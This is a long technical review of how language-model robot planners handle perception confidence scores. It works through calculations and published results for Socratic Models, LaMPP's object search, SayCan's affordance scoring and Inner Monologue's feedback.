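Real steps are seldom independent. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole plan could succeed anywhere from 50 to 95 percent of the time. The rate would be 95 percent if failures always came together, for instance because the camera was misaligned on one day in twenty and fine on the others. It would be 50 percent if no run ever had more than one failure. In the Socratic Models robot, the detector names the objects once, at the start, so a wrong name affects every step that involves that object. This concentrates the failures in fewer runs, with more failed steps in each.

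Retries help here, as in the five-step mug task. One independent retry per step raises the success rate from 60 to about 98 percent, or to about 77 percent if the robot notices only half of its failures. But a retry achieves little when the cause of the failure persists. A robot that grasped the sugar bowl because it was listed as a mug will reach for the sugar bowl again. Tests of Inner Monologue, a robot system that reports the result of each step to its language model, later measured the gain from such feedback.

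Scores are also useful because some steps are riskier than others. Suppose eight steps succeed 99 percent of the time and two succeed 80 percent of the time. The average is still about 95 percent and the whole task still succeeds only 59 percent of the time, but most of the risk is now in two steps. If a second look at each of those steps removed its risk, the task would succeed 92 percent of the time. A planner without scores can't tell which two steps to check, so it would have to check all ten or guess.

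### Writing the confidence into the prompt

Engineers can write confidence into the text, but the captioning prompt in Socratic Models uses the same hedge for every object. It introduces the detected objects with "I think there might be a", whether their scores are high or low. Apart from the order of the names, this conveys no more than a bare list.

Hedging phrases are an unreliable way to convey a score, even if they vary with it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability for each phrase when GPT-4o answers a set of science questions. "I think" averages 0.71, above "almost certain" at 0.68, and "pretty clear" averages 0.36. Those figures are for one model and one dataset, but anyone who chains models through hedged sentences would have to check the scale for each pair of models.

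A prompt could avoid that problem by including a number, as in "mug (0.70)". Li and colleagues considered this in 2023 but wrote that there is "no guarantee" a language model will use the number correctly, citing the trouble that the largest models of the time still had with arithmetic in prompts. That is no longer a good reason to expect failure.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this skill directly in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-5.5 a probability and a table of costs and asked which of two actions had the lower expected cost. The model chose correctly every time with a medium amount of reasoning and 87.7 percent of the time without reasoning. One of their nine cost tables matches the mug problem. In that table, one kind of error costs 9 and the other costs 1, which gives a threshold of 0.9. In the mug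 problem, a wrong grasp costs 9 more than looking, and a needless look costs 1.

So a strong model that has time to reason can use a stated probability, at least when the prompt also states the costs and asks for a choice. Sun and colleagues also gave each model the same evidence with all nine cost tables and checked whether its choices switched from one action to the other at a single point, as they must if the model bases them on a single probability. GPT-5.5 with reasoning passed every time. Qwen 3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model that ran without reasoning, passed 71 percent of the time on the simplest problems and 45 percent on the hardest. A robot planner that has to answer every few seconds may be closer to Qwen's condition than to GPT-5.5's.

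The results are much worse when the number describes the model's own answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For a penalty of 9, the threshold is again 0.9. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

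Scores improved when Wang and colleagues applied the threshold formula themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models they report for this set improved, but they still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because many were badly overconfident.

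Differences between the two experiments probably explain the gap. Sun and colleagues' prompt supplied the probability and posed an explicit choice between costs. In the other test, the models had to judge when to withhold their own answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a built-in tendency to answer. A robot prompt containing "mug (0.70)" falls between the two. Its number comes from another model, which helps, but the prompt usually asks for a plan and doesn't mention costs. Neither team tested a robot, so the 100 percent result is not a forecast of how one would perform.

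A planner that combines several looks at the same object also has to update on new evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models updated roughly according to Bayes' rule, but they deviated from it systematically, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

The format of the text matters too. *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a system that turns camera images into a list of objects, each with a direction, a distance and a "confident" or "uncertain" tag. In an exploratory test with perfect perception, a flat list scored 0.955 and a prose caption with the same content scored 0.804. The tags didn't remove the need for filtering. When the researchers added detections from a model that accepts any object name, one image with no benches produced 86 bench detections. They now let that model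 add at most two objects of a class, only when the other detectors have found none of that class, and always tagged "uncertain".

Some recent robot systems are designed to pass uncertainty to the planner. In *D-World* (2026), the planner reads the uncertainties that the perception module reports and tries candidate movements in several simulated copies of the scene. If the outcomes differ between copies, the planner has a reason to test the object gently before a delicate action. The planner also outputs a confidence score for each movement, but the system only records it and doesn't use it to stop the robot. *Grounded in Imagination* (2026) keeps the robot's belief as text, in a set of questions and answers about what the robot hasn't yet found out, and revises it every round.

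The other option is to do the calculation outside the language model, as Wang and colleagues did with their threshold. For robots, Azran and colleagues' system collects a vision-language model's probabilities for facts such as "the bowl is in the cabinet" and passes the resulting belief to a conventional planner, which searches for a plan likely to work across the possible states. But according to *Tru-POMDP* (2025), methods that combine language models with planning algorithms generally assume that the robot can see everything relevant, so adding a conventional planner isn't enough by itself.

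### Models that correct one another

A second reply is that a chain of models can repair its own mistakes, since each model has knowledge the others lack. The evidence from the first-person video system in Socratic Models is mixed. No model corrected the false hamster on the staircase before it appeared in the system's answers, and Zeng and colleagues report that over-counting is a common failure, particularly when false detections enter the written log of the day.

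A sound model helped repair the staircase summary. The language model suggested five sounds that might be audible there, including creaking stairs and a barking dog. The sound model compared them with the recording, which was mostly piano music, and footsteps matched best. With footsteps added to the prompt, the new summary no longer mentioned the hamster.

The repair used information from the recording that the image didn't contain. A language model working alone can only remove what seems implausible, and it might remove rare events that are real. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a purple unicorn, which could be real on Halloween. Suppose one street scene in a thousand contains a unicorn costume. If the image is 20 times as likely with a unicorn present as without one, the chance that it's there is about 2 percent, and ignoring it is reasonable. If the image is 20,000 times as likely,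 the chance is about 95 percent. Both images might produce the label "unicorn", and a language model that reads only the label has to treat them alike.

For a household robot, rare observations may matter most. A cat asleep in the washing machine is unusual enough for a language model to discount, and starting the machine could kill it. Even a 2 percent chance that the cat is there would justify looking again, but if the planner leaves the cat out of its summary, nothing in the summary would prompt a second look.

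### When the label is enough

Discarding the score does no harm when the same action is best for every belief that produces a given word. In the mug example, this happens if the penalty for a wrong grasp is only 1.5 because the robot can put the object back. The confidence below which the robot should look again then falls from 0.9 to about 0.33. The robot should therefore grasp with either the 0.70 or the 0.95 detector, and the planner needs only the word.

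Reliable perception similarly limits how much the scores can help. If the object is a mug in 99 percent of the cases where the detector reports one, and a mistake carries a loss of 10, always grasping has an average loss of 0.1. The scores can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.1 per grasp. But if a mistake carried a loss of 1,000, the same error rate would produce an average loss of 10 per grasp, and the scores could help a lot.

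Good feedback reduces the harm from mistakes, provided that the robot can detect the error and undo it. For example, the robot might detect from the weight that it has picked up a full sugar bowl instead of an empty mug. But feedback that arrives after the sugar has spilled is too late for this task.

The coloured-block demonstrations in Socratic Models nearly meet all of these conditions. The overhead camera and the four colours made detection easier, a misplaced block did no damage, and a person could type "undo that". Kitchens have small objects in poor light, and some mistakes there are permanent.

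Passing on the scores can also lead to unnecessary checks if the planner uses them badly. A second look is useless when every likely answer leads to the same action, yet *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites evidence that language models make checks that can't change their decision. Its own test worlds include cases where looking does harm by removing an option. A robot could similarly ruin a soufflé by opening the oven to check on it.

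## A controlled comparison in household object search

The mug calculation shows that discarding a score can change the best action, but not how often this happens to a working robot. Measuring that requires running two systems in the same houses and letting only one keep its probabilities. Li and colleagues ran such a test in 2023, comparing a chained planner in the style of Socratic Models with their own method, LaMPP (Language Models as Probabilistic Priors), which combines probabilities from GPT-3 with those of an observation model.

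### The houses and the base agent

A simulated robot starts in an unfamiliar house and has to find a given kind of object, such as a toilet, a television or a plant. At each step it receives a colour image with depth, a compass reading and its own coordinates. Li and colleagues took the task from the 2022 Habitat Challenge, a competition in simulated navigation, and made it easier by giving the robot a map showing the position and type of every room, but not of any objects. Two of the researchers labelled the rooms by hand because the dataset had no room labels at the time. Li and colleagues also left out every episode in which the target was on another floor.

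An existing agent, Stubborn (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022), handles movement and vision. It explores by heading in one direction until it finds no way forward. Its vision network scores every visible spot for every kind of object. When a spot's score for the target passes 0.5, the agent walks up to it, and a small classifier usually decides whether to stop there. The classifier uses four numbers collected during the episode: how many images showed the spot, the sum and the maximum of its scores for the target, and its highest score for any other kind of object.

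This agent's weak point is deciding when to stop. Even with the classifier, false detections caused about 45 percent (±9 points) of its failures, almost three times as many as the next most common cause. Luo and colleagues point out that a network that is right in 90 percent of images isn't good enough, because one false detection can end the search, as in the loop that looks for an apple. In one of their examples, the agent recognises a sofa in three images, mistakes it for a bed in the fourth, and stops.

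### Two ways to use GPT-3

The chained planner uses GPT-3 to choose the order in which the robot searches rooms. The prompt lists the rooms on the map (e.g. three bathrooms, one living room and one bedroom), gives the target object, and ends with "First, go to each". GPT-3 completes the sentence with a room type, and the robot visits every room of that type, nearest first. If it doesn't find the object, the prompt continues with "If not found, go to each" and GPT-3 gives another type. The base agent decides when to stop. So the chained system uses the detector's confidence only below the high-level policy, where GPT-3's knowledge of houses has no influence.

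LaMPP asks GPT-3 about one room type and one object at a time. The prompt is a statement such as "A kitchen has a toilet:", and GPT-3 gives a probability to each of two continuations, "plausible" and "implausible". The share that goes to "plausible" becomes the prior, $p(y \mid r, g)$. Here $g$ is the goal object, $r$ is the type of room, and $y$ stands for the goal object being where the robot is. The robot uses this number in two decisions:

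$$\text{next room} = \arg\max_{r\ \text{not yet visited}} p(y \mid r, g) \qquad\qquad \text{stop if } \; p(y \mid x)\; p(y \mid r, g) > \tau$$

The robot goes to the centre of the unvisited room with the highest prior and explores at random for a fixed number of steps. For every image $x$ along the way, it rescales the base agent's confidence that the target is present to a probability $p(y \mid x)$ and multiplies this by the room's prior. If the product is above the threshold $\tau$, the search ends.

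The robot needs only a ranking to choose a room, and a list in words can provide one. Li and colleagues therefore describe the two systems' room choices as functionally equivalent and attribute LaMPP's advantage to the stopping rule. LaMPP also needs fewer calls to GPT-3 because it collects a fixed set of answers once and reuses them in every house, while the chained planner needs a new answer for every choice in every episode.

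### A doubtful toilet in two rooms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the base agent sees a white object at an awkward angle and gives "toilet" a probability of 0.6. GPT-3's prior for a toilet is 0.95 in a bathroom and 0.05 in a kitchen, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.4.

| | Bathroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's probability, $p(y \mid x)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3's prior, $p(y \mid r, g)$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
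| Product | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| LaMPP's decision | Stop | Keep searching |

The chained robot's stopping rule doesn't depend on the room, so the robot treats a score of 0.6 the same way in the kitchen and the bathroom. If it accepts that score, it will stop in front of a white kitchen bin, but if it rejects the score, it will walk past a real toilet in the bathroom.

LaMPP in effect gives each room its own detector threshold, $\tau / p(y \mid r, g)$. With these numbers, the threshold is 0.42 in the bathroom and 8 in the kitchen. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the robot would never accept a toilet in a kitchen, however confident the detector was. This does little harm with toilets, but a kitchen threshold above 1 for televisions would make the robot miss the ones that many homes have there.

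The problem comes from using the plain product, which is how Li and colleagues write the score in their appendix. Bayes' rule also requires dividing by the total for both possibilities, toilet and no toilet. If the detector's score $s$ assumes even odds beforehand and the prior is $p$, the result is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-s)(1-p)}$$

For the doubtful object, this gives 97 percent in the bathroom and 7 percent in the kitchen, so the decisions stay the same. For a very clear detection of 0.99 in the kitchen, it gives 84 percent, and the robot would stop. Strong evidence can then outweigh the prior, which is the main reason to keep both numbers.

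### Success rates and their noise

Li and colleagues measured how often the robot reached its target. They averaged the results once with equal weight for each object class and once with equal weight for each episode. They also tested a version of LaMPP with a uniform prior, in which every type of room is equally likely to hold the target, and a version that used GPT-3's prior to choose rooms but not to decide when to stop.

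| System | Success averaged over object classes | Success averaged over episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent alone | 52.7% | 53.8% |
| LaMPP with a uniform prior | 52.1% | 51.7% |
| Model chaining | 61.2% | 65.3% |
| LaMPP without the room prior when stopping | 58.8% | 64.9% |
| Full LaMPP | 66.5% | 65.9% |

Knowing where things usually are helped a lot. With a map but a uniform prior, the robot did no better than the base agent, which had no map. Chaining, which supplied that knowledge as a plain list of rooms, beat the base agent by 11.5 points averaged over episodes, about 95 percent of LaMPP's 12.1-point gain. Averaged over classes, it gained 8.5 points against LaMPP's 13.8, or a little over 60 percent.

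The gap of 0.6 points per episode is too small to mean much. Li and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of episodes. If they ran 1,000 episodes, a success rate of 65 percent would have a sampling uncertainty of about 3 points either way. Luo and colleagues reported intervals of that size for the base agent in their tests, and found that a difference of 2 points between two versions of it was not statistically significant. Two systems that search the same houses can be compared more precisely episode by episode, but the LaMPP paper does not include this analysis.

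Chaining and the version of LaMPP without the prior at the stopping step are nearly the same system, since both rank rooms with GPT-3 and decide when to stop from the detector's evidence alone, yet their class averages differ by 2.4 points. The gap might come from chance or from small differences in the prompts and stopping rules. Either way, a class average can evidently move by a couple of points for reasons unrelated to whether the high-level policy keeps its probabilities.

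That leaves LaMPP's 5.3-point lead over chaining in the class average, which is about twice as large. Televisions seem to account for all of it. Compared with the base agent, LaMPP's success at finding televisions rose by 33.0 points and chaining's fell by 4.2. The 2022 challenge had six kinds of target. If the test included all six, the 37.2-point difference on televisions adds 6.2 points to the class average. That is more than the whole gap, so chaining must have been about a point ahead on average across the other five. Televisions were probably rare targets, since such a big change barely moved the per-episode figure.

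It is unclear why chaining did so badly with televisions. One possible cause is a false alarm in an unlikely room, which LaMPP's stopping rule is meant to prevent. But the two systems also gave GPT-3 different prompts, so it could have ranked the rooms for a television differently, even though the two ways of choosing a room are equivalent as procedures.

The comparison between the last two rows of the table is better evidence, because they differ only in the stopping rule. Removing the room prior from that rule lowered the class average by 7.7 points and the per-episode average by 1.0 point.

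The drop may not come entirely from losing knowledge about rooms, however. The prior is never above 1, so leaving it out raises every score, and with the same threshold the robot would stop more readily in every room. Li and colleagues don't report whether they reset the threshold for this version. If they didn't, a stricter threshold might have recovered some of the loss without any knowledge of rooms.

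### Image labels and the order of actions

In another test from the same study, chaining clearly reduced accuracy. A vision network divided photographs of rooms into segments and labeled each one. Chaining and LaMPP then each used GPT-3's knowledge to try to correct the labels. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each kind of object, averaged over 37 kinds. The network alone scored 47.8, chaining 37.5 and LaMPP 48.3.

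In the chained version, the prompt lists the labels that the network found and a room type that GPT-3 predicted from them. It ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The thing that looks like curtain is actually", which GPT-3 completes with the final label. LaMPP instead combines the network's probability for a label with GPT-3's estimates of which objects look alike and which belong in the same room. Both methods fixed the network's worst error, labeling almost every shower curtain as a window curtain. But chaining also made some correct labels wrong, and the overlap for toilets fell by 37.2 points.

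This is stronger evidence for keeping the scores than the navigation test, because GPT-3 had no way to tell a confident label from a doubtful one and rewrote both. The prompt's wording may have made things worse, though, because "looks like" and "actually" suggest that the label is wrong. LaMPP's average gain over the network was also only 0.5 points across 37 kinds of object, and the 18.9-point improvement on shower curtains is enough to produce all of it.

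LaMPP helped least with the order of actions. The task was to divide instructional videos into steps, and GPT-3 supplied a prior for which step follows which. When the training data contained no information about order, the share of real steps that LaMPP identified rose from 46.0 to 47.9 percent per video. When the data lacked only one common transition per task, it rose from 40.9 to 41.2 percent. GPT-3 tended to return the actions in the order in which the prompt listed them, although the prompt described the list as unordered. Li and colleagues tried more than 20 prompts without finding one that worked reliably. Robot planners also use language models to order steps, and no method of combining probabilities can do much with a prior that reflects the layout of the prompt. This evidence is about GPT-3, not current models.

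### Newer models as a source of priors

Later researchers have given newer models the role that GPT-3 had in LaMPP, which is to supply knowledge of which objects belong in which rooms. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, compared this knowledge in two open-weight models with scans of real rooms. The models agreed fairly well with the scans, with rank correlations of 0.75 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.67 for Gemma-4-31B.

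The models were much worse at predicting where in a room an object would be. Miura simulated a search that examines the most probable parts of a room first. With no prior, the search covered about half the room before finding the target. With a prior built from other real rooms it covered 21 to 35 percent, and with Qwen's prior 43 to 47 percent. Smoothing the priors helped, but neither model's prior achieved more than 58 percent of the reduction in area searched that the real-room prior gave. A language model can reasonably choose which room the robot searches, but it shouldn't choose where in the room to look.

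LaMPP also relied on room labels that people had added. In the 2023 thesis *Applications of Large Language Models for Robot Navigation and Scene Understanding*, Chen, one of LaMPP's developers, studied how a robot could infer these labels from the objects it sees. Methods that used language models labelled rooms better than standard classifiers that used only images.

 

LaMPP's robot goes to the most probable room even if it is at the far end of the house. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, tested a planner that weighs probability against distance. Their robot knows where the beds, tables and cabinets are, but not what is in them. A language model estimates the probability $P(a)$ that place $a$ holds the target, and the planner minimises the expected walking distance:

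$$Q(a) = D(a) + \big(1 - P(a)\big)\, Q(\text{next place})$$

Here $D(a)$ is the distance to the place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lost wallet is on the bedside table, 10 metres away, with probability 0.5, or on the sofa, 2 metres away, with probability 0.3. The bedside table and the sofa are 9 metres apart. Counting only these two places, the expected walk is 14.5 metres if the robot starts with the bedside table and 8.3 metres if it starts with the sofa. A robot that ranked places by probability would start with the bedside table. The expected walk depends on the size of each probability, which a bare list of places omits.

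The rival system asked the language model to name the next place directly, with the distances between rooms in the prompt. In 150 simulated homes, a robot that always went to the nearest unsearched place travelled an average distance of 354. With GPT-5 Mini, direct choice lowered this to 275 and the planner to between 242 and 264, depending on the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct choice averaged 233 and the planner between 216 and 266. The 266 came from a minimal prompt that didn't describe the house, so a planner with poor probabilities can do worse than direct choice. Direct choice again achieved most of the best planner's improvement over the nearest-place robot, 71 percent with GPT-5 Mini and 87 percent with Gemini. The simulated robot saw the contents of a place without error as soon as it arrived, so these results cover where to go but not the stopping problem.

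A search also produces new evidence. LaMPP crosses a room off its list after one visit, even if the robot has seen only part of it. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) turned GPT-4o's answers to multiple-choice questions about rooms and surfaces into a starting belief about where objects are, and revised it with Bayes' rule after every look. If the robot is 50 percent sure that an apple is in the kitchen, sees 40 percent of the kitchen and finds no apple, their formula lowers the belief to about 38 percent. Seeing a banana there would raise the belief, because similar objects tend to be together.

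This reduced planning and execution time in simulation by an average of 62.7 percent compared with a system without GPT-4o's knowledge. Kim and colleagues also tested letting GPT-4o revise the belief. When GPT-4o supplied the starting belief as well, this version was slower than the best method in all six house layouts, but the 95 percent interval for the difference included zero in five of them. The difference was clearer when the researchers placed objects at random, so that common sense misled the robot. The systems with Bayesian updates always finished, while those in which GPT-4o revised the belief exceeded the limit of 100 new plans in three of five runs. Five runs are few, but the result fits the idea that a prior should give way to evidence at a known rate.

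Other recent systems keep a similar belief. In *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026), a language model infers which objects and furniture belong together, and a planner maintains an exact belief over the furniture. A belief can also help without a language model. *Integrating Deep RL and Bayesian Inference for ObjectNav in Mobile Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that combines calibrated detections into a belief map and learns where to go next. This method had the highest success rate among those compared, although false and missed detections still slowed the robot down.

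*Knowing Where to Look* (Agarwal, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result from a physical robot. A two-armed robot searched an office with a snack area for things like a stapler in a pile of supplies or duct tape in a closed drawer. For each object in view, the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro estimates the probability that it is, contains or hides the target. The system adds up this evidence from clearly different viewpoints and combines it with a 3D map of what the robot has and hasn't seen. It keeps each estimate between 0.001 and 0.999 so that no single answer can decide the result, which avoids the kitchen-toilet problem in LaMPP's product.

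With the combined system, the robot retrieved the target in 14 of 16 trials. A planner in which a language model chose the next step from a list of detected objects and their relations succeeded in 7, and a system that used only the geometry of the room succeeded in 8. The combined system succeeded in every trial where either of the other two did, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.016 and p = 0.031). Unlike the LaMPP comparison, this one changes several things at once. The language-model planner lacked the probabilities, but it also had no map of unseen space, and it often kept inspecting objects it had already found. In one search for a book that began facing the kitchen, it opened a snack drawer and a cabinet and ran out of time before it reached the bookshelf.

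Both failures of the combined system involved a glue bottle on the floor beside an office drawer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to how the robot chose its actions, not to an error in its belief about where the bottle could be. The robot always chose the action that would reveal the most total probability, so it kept choosing to look at larger areas instead of the small patch of hidden floor.

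## Kitchen and tabletop trials of SayCan and Inner Monologue

Most of the object-search tests ran in simulation, where a robot that decides to open a cupboard never fumbles the handle. In 2022, two overlapping teams at Google tried language-model planners on physical robots, and each repaired a different part of the Socratic Models design. SayCan, the kitchen robot of Ahn and colleagues, adds a number for whether a skill would work right now. The system that Huang, Xia and colleagues describe in *Inner Monologue* (2022) writes the outcome of each step back into the planner's prompt. (Wenlong Huang was also the first author of the zero-shot planner.)

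### How SayCan chooses a skill

SayCan uses PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to score the robot's skills as possible next steps. The prompt contains 17 worked examples, each a request followed by numbered steps. For a new request, the program computes the probability that PaLM assigns to each skill's description as the next step. PaLM therefore can't suggest using a vacuum cleaner if the robot doesn't have one. After the robot tries the best-scoring skill, the program adds its description to the list of steps and scores every skill again, until the option "done" scores highest.

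The second number is the affordance score, an estimate of the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. Ahn and colleagues trained a network to produce it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its attempts. The reward was 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

A skill can advance the instruction by succeeding or by failing, so the probability of progress has two terms:

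$$P(\text{progress}) = P(\text{success})\,P(\text{progress} \mid \text{success}) + P(\text{failure})\,P(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure})$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also use the language model's score as the probability that a successful skill makes progress. This leaves a simple rule:

$$\text{next skill} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; p(c \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i)$$

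Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the current state, $\ell$ is the description of a skill, and $c$ means that the skill succeeds.

The project's website shows a case in which the affordance scores overrule the language model. PaLM prefers "pick up the sponge", but the robot isn't near a sponge, so it chooses "find a sponge" instead. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| Next skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
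|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Ahn and colleagues had to adjust the affordance values by hand. The picking network gave values of about 0.2 when a grasp was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so they subtracted 0.2, divided by 0.3, and clipped the result to between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0.23 becomes the 0.10 in the table. These constants can decide a close case. A raw value of 0.38 becomes 0.60, the product for picking rises to 0.30, and the robot reaches for the sponge. With an upper constant of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same raw value would become 0.45, the product would be 0.23, and the robot would keep looking.

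Only the picking skills used a learned score in SayCan's main trial. The score for driving somewhere depended on distance, on a scale that ran to 100 metres, so it was close to 1 everywhere in a kitchen. Putting an object down always scored 1.0, and "done" always scored 0.1. The picking scores came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but a different policy, trained to imitate people, moved the arm because it succeeded more often.

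### What the product leaves out

The assumption about failure fits a gripper that closes on air, but other failures do damage. Suppose someone wants water, and PaLM scores picking up a glass at 0.50 and a plastic cup at 0.45, with affordance scores of 0.80 and 0.85. The products are 0.40 and 0.38, so the robot reaches for the glass, although it would fail one time in five and might break it. A failure can also be useful. A robot that opens a cupboard and finds no mug has made progress, because it can rule out that cupboard.

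SayCan keeps no belief over hidden states. Its picking network scores what the camera shows now, and the rule can't represent, for example, a 30 percent chance that the mugs are in the dishwasher. The trial avoided this problem because Ahn and colleagues assumed that the robot knew where every object was. "Find a sponge" sent the robot to stored coordinates, so the trial didn't test the searching that LaMPP was built for.

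The scores aren't calibrated either. PaLM's score is the probability of a string, so it is affected by the string's length and by synonyms that share the probability, and the affordance score depends on constants that the researchers tuned. The ranking can still be correct despite these errors, but the 0.27 in the table doesn't mean a 27 percent chance of progress.

The rule also has no option to decline or ask. It picks the skill with the largest product, even if that product is 0.02 and the next largest is 0.01. When no skill is feasible, the fixed score for "done" ends the plan without telling the person why. Ren and colleagues later worked on this problem with a method for asking for help that has a statistical guarantee.

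### The trial of 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot, a wheeled base with one arm, on 101 instructions in two kitchens, a real office kitchen and a mock copy of it where the robot had also learned its skills. The kitchens had 15 kinds of object and five known locations. Three people judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and three watched the robot and judged whether it had carried the instruction out. A plan or run counted as a success if at least two of the three judges said so.

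In the mock kitchen, 84 percent of the plans were right and the robot completed 74 percent of the tasks. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. The table breaks the results down by type of instruction.

| Type of instruction (number) | Plan right, mock kitchen | Plan right without affordance scores | Task done, mock kitchen | Task done, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill (15) | 100% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
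| Indirect nouns, such as "a fruit" (15) | 67% | 53% | 47% | 40% |
| Indirect verbs, such as "restock" (15) | 100% | 87% | 93% | 73% |
| Every step spelled out (15) | 93% | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Different starting states (11) | 64% | 18% | 55% | 55% |
| Requests from the public (15) | 87% | 67% | 87% | 60% |
| Long tasks (15) | 73% | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| All (101) | 84% | 67% | 74% | 60% |

(For the real kitchen, the paper's figures by type add up to 80 correct plans and 59 completed tasks, or 79 and 58 percent, so its totals may contain a small slip.)

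Affordance scores raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85. Nine of the 17 extra plans came from single-skill requests and from instructions with different starting states, where the right step depends most on where the robot is and what it is holding. The scores added no correct plans for instructions that spelled out every step.

Ichter and Hausman (2022), two of SayCan's developers, wrote in their project summary *Towards Helpful Robots* that grounding with affordance scores nearly halves errors. This matches the comparison in the table, where the share of wrong plans fell from 33 to 16 percent. A second version without affordance scores let PaLM write steps freely and replaced each with the most similar skill, much as the zero-shot planner had done. It got 74 percent of its plans right, so SayCan made about 40 percent fewer errors than this version. With FLAN, a smaller language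 model, Ichter and Hausman report a larger gain, from 38 to 70 percent of plans correct. These comparisons cover only plans, because the robot never carried out the ungrounded ones.

Moving SayCan from the mock kitchen to the real one hurt execution more than planning. The rate of correct plans fell by 3 percentage points, and the rate of completed tasks fell by 14. When instructions spelled out every step, the planner did equally well in both kitchens, but the robot completed 87 percent of the tasks in the mock kitchen and 47 percent in the real one. Across all 101 instructions, about 16 failures in the mock kitchen came from a wrong plan and 10 from a skill that failed during a correct plan. In the real kitchen, the counts were about 19 and 21.

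Ahn and colleagues attribute 65 percent of the errors to the language model and 35 percent to the affordance scores. They report this split next to the 84 percent planning figure, so it appears to cover only the wrong plans. If so, it represents ten or eleven language-model errors and five or six affordance errors, too few for the percentages to be precise. It also leaves out failed skills, which were the largest group of failures in the real kitchen.

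### How SayCan's plans went wrong

Most failures on long tasks came from stopping early, as when someone asked for two things and the language model chose "done" after the robot had brought one. The fixed affordance score of 0.1 for "done" makes this less likely. If the next skill has an affordance score of 0.9, the robot stops only if PaLM's probability for "done" is more than nine times its probability for that skill. In one recorded run, this kept the robot going after it had delivered the first of two sodas. But if PaLM gives "done" a probability of 0.50 and "find a pepsi" 0.04, the products are 0.050 and 0.036, so the robot stops after delivering one soda.

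PaLM relied mainly on the examples in its prompt to end a plan at the right point. Ahn and colleagues tested this in a text-only simulation with 50 instructions. Without examples, PaLM got about half the plans right if the researchers ignored the ending, and 10 percent if the plan also had to end properly. With all 17 examples, it got 88 percent right by either standard.

The planner also handled negation poorly, a common weakness in language models of the time. It often failed on requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple", probably because the word "apple" made "find an apple" a more likely continuation. Indirect descriptions, such as a drink with caffeine, caused similar trouble. Ahn and colleagues then had PaLM write a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills. With this change, the planner chose the lime soda when asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine.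 The paper shows several such successes but gives no success rate.

SayCan also made errors in judging the robot's own state. Eleven instructions tested this, most of them by repeating a request from different starting points. For instance, the robot had to put a coke can on the far counter when it started beside the person, at the table, at the table with the can in its gripper, or at the counter with the can in its gripper. PaLM receives the same text in all four cases, so only the affordance scores can show that the robot already holds the can. Four of the 11 plans were wrong, generally because the affordance scores misjudged the situation. The affordance score for putting things down doesn't help because it is fixed at 1.0. Ahn and colleagues justified this by arguing that language is enough to show that placing comes after picking, but no picking step appears in the text if the robot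 starts with the can in its gripper.

In a separate test of 21 queries involving drawers, such as "restock the coke and pepsi into the drawer", every plan was right, but the robot completed 33 percent of the tasks. It often failed to open the drawer far enough to put anything in, or to close it fully. It succeeded 83 percent of the time at hiding a 7up in the drawer, 17 percent at restocking one coke, and never at restocking a coke and a pepsi.

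The affordance scores should have reflected this, but Ahn and colleagues had replaced the learned score for drawer skills with a rule that counted them all as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. The product of the language and affordance scores therefore contained no information about the reliability of the weakest skill in the plan. The team had left drawer skills out of the main trial because those skills weren't consistent enough for long tasks, so the 74 percent applies to skills already selected for reliability.

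### Outcomes as text in Inner Monologue

SayCan adds a skill to its list of steps once the robot has tried it. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the list still contains "pick up the sponge", and PaLM continues as if the robot were holding it. The next round of affordance scores may or may not correct this. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

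Inner Monologue puts the missing information into the prompt, in three main forms. Success feedback reports whether the last skill worked. Object feedback lists what is visible. Scene feedback, which Huang and colleagues used only in simulation, lists the parts of the goal that the robot has achieved so far. Here is a short run with invented objects, in the style of the tabletop version:

```
detector   visible: grey block, red block          hidden: none
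planner    pick_place("grey block", "red block")
checker    successful: False
planner    pick_place("grey block", "red block")
checker    successful: True
detector   visible: grey block, white block        hidden: red block
planner    pick_place("white block", "grey block")
```

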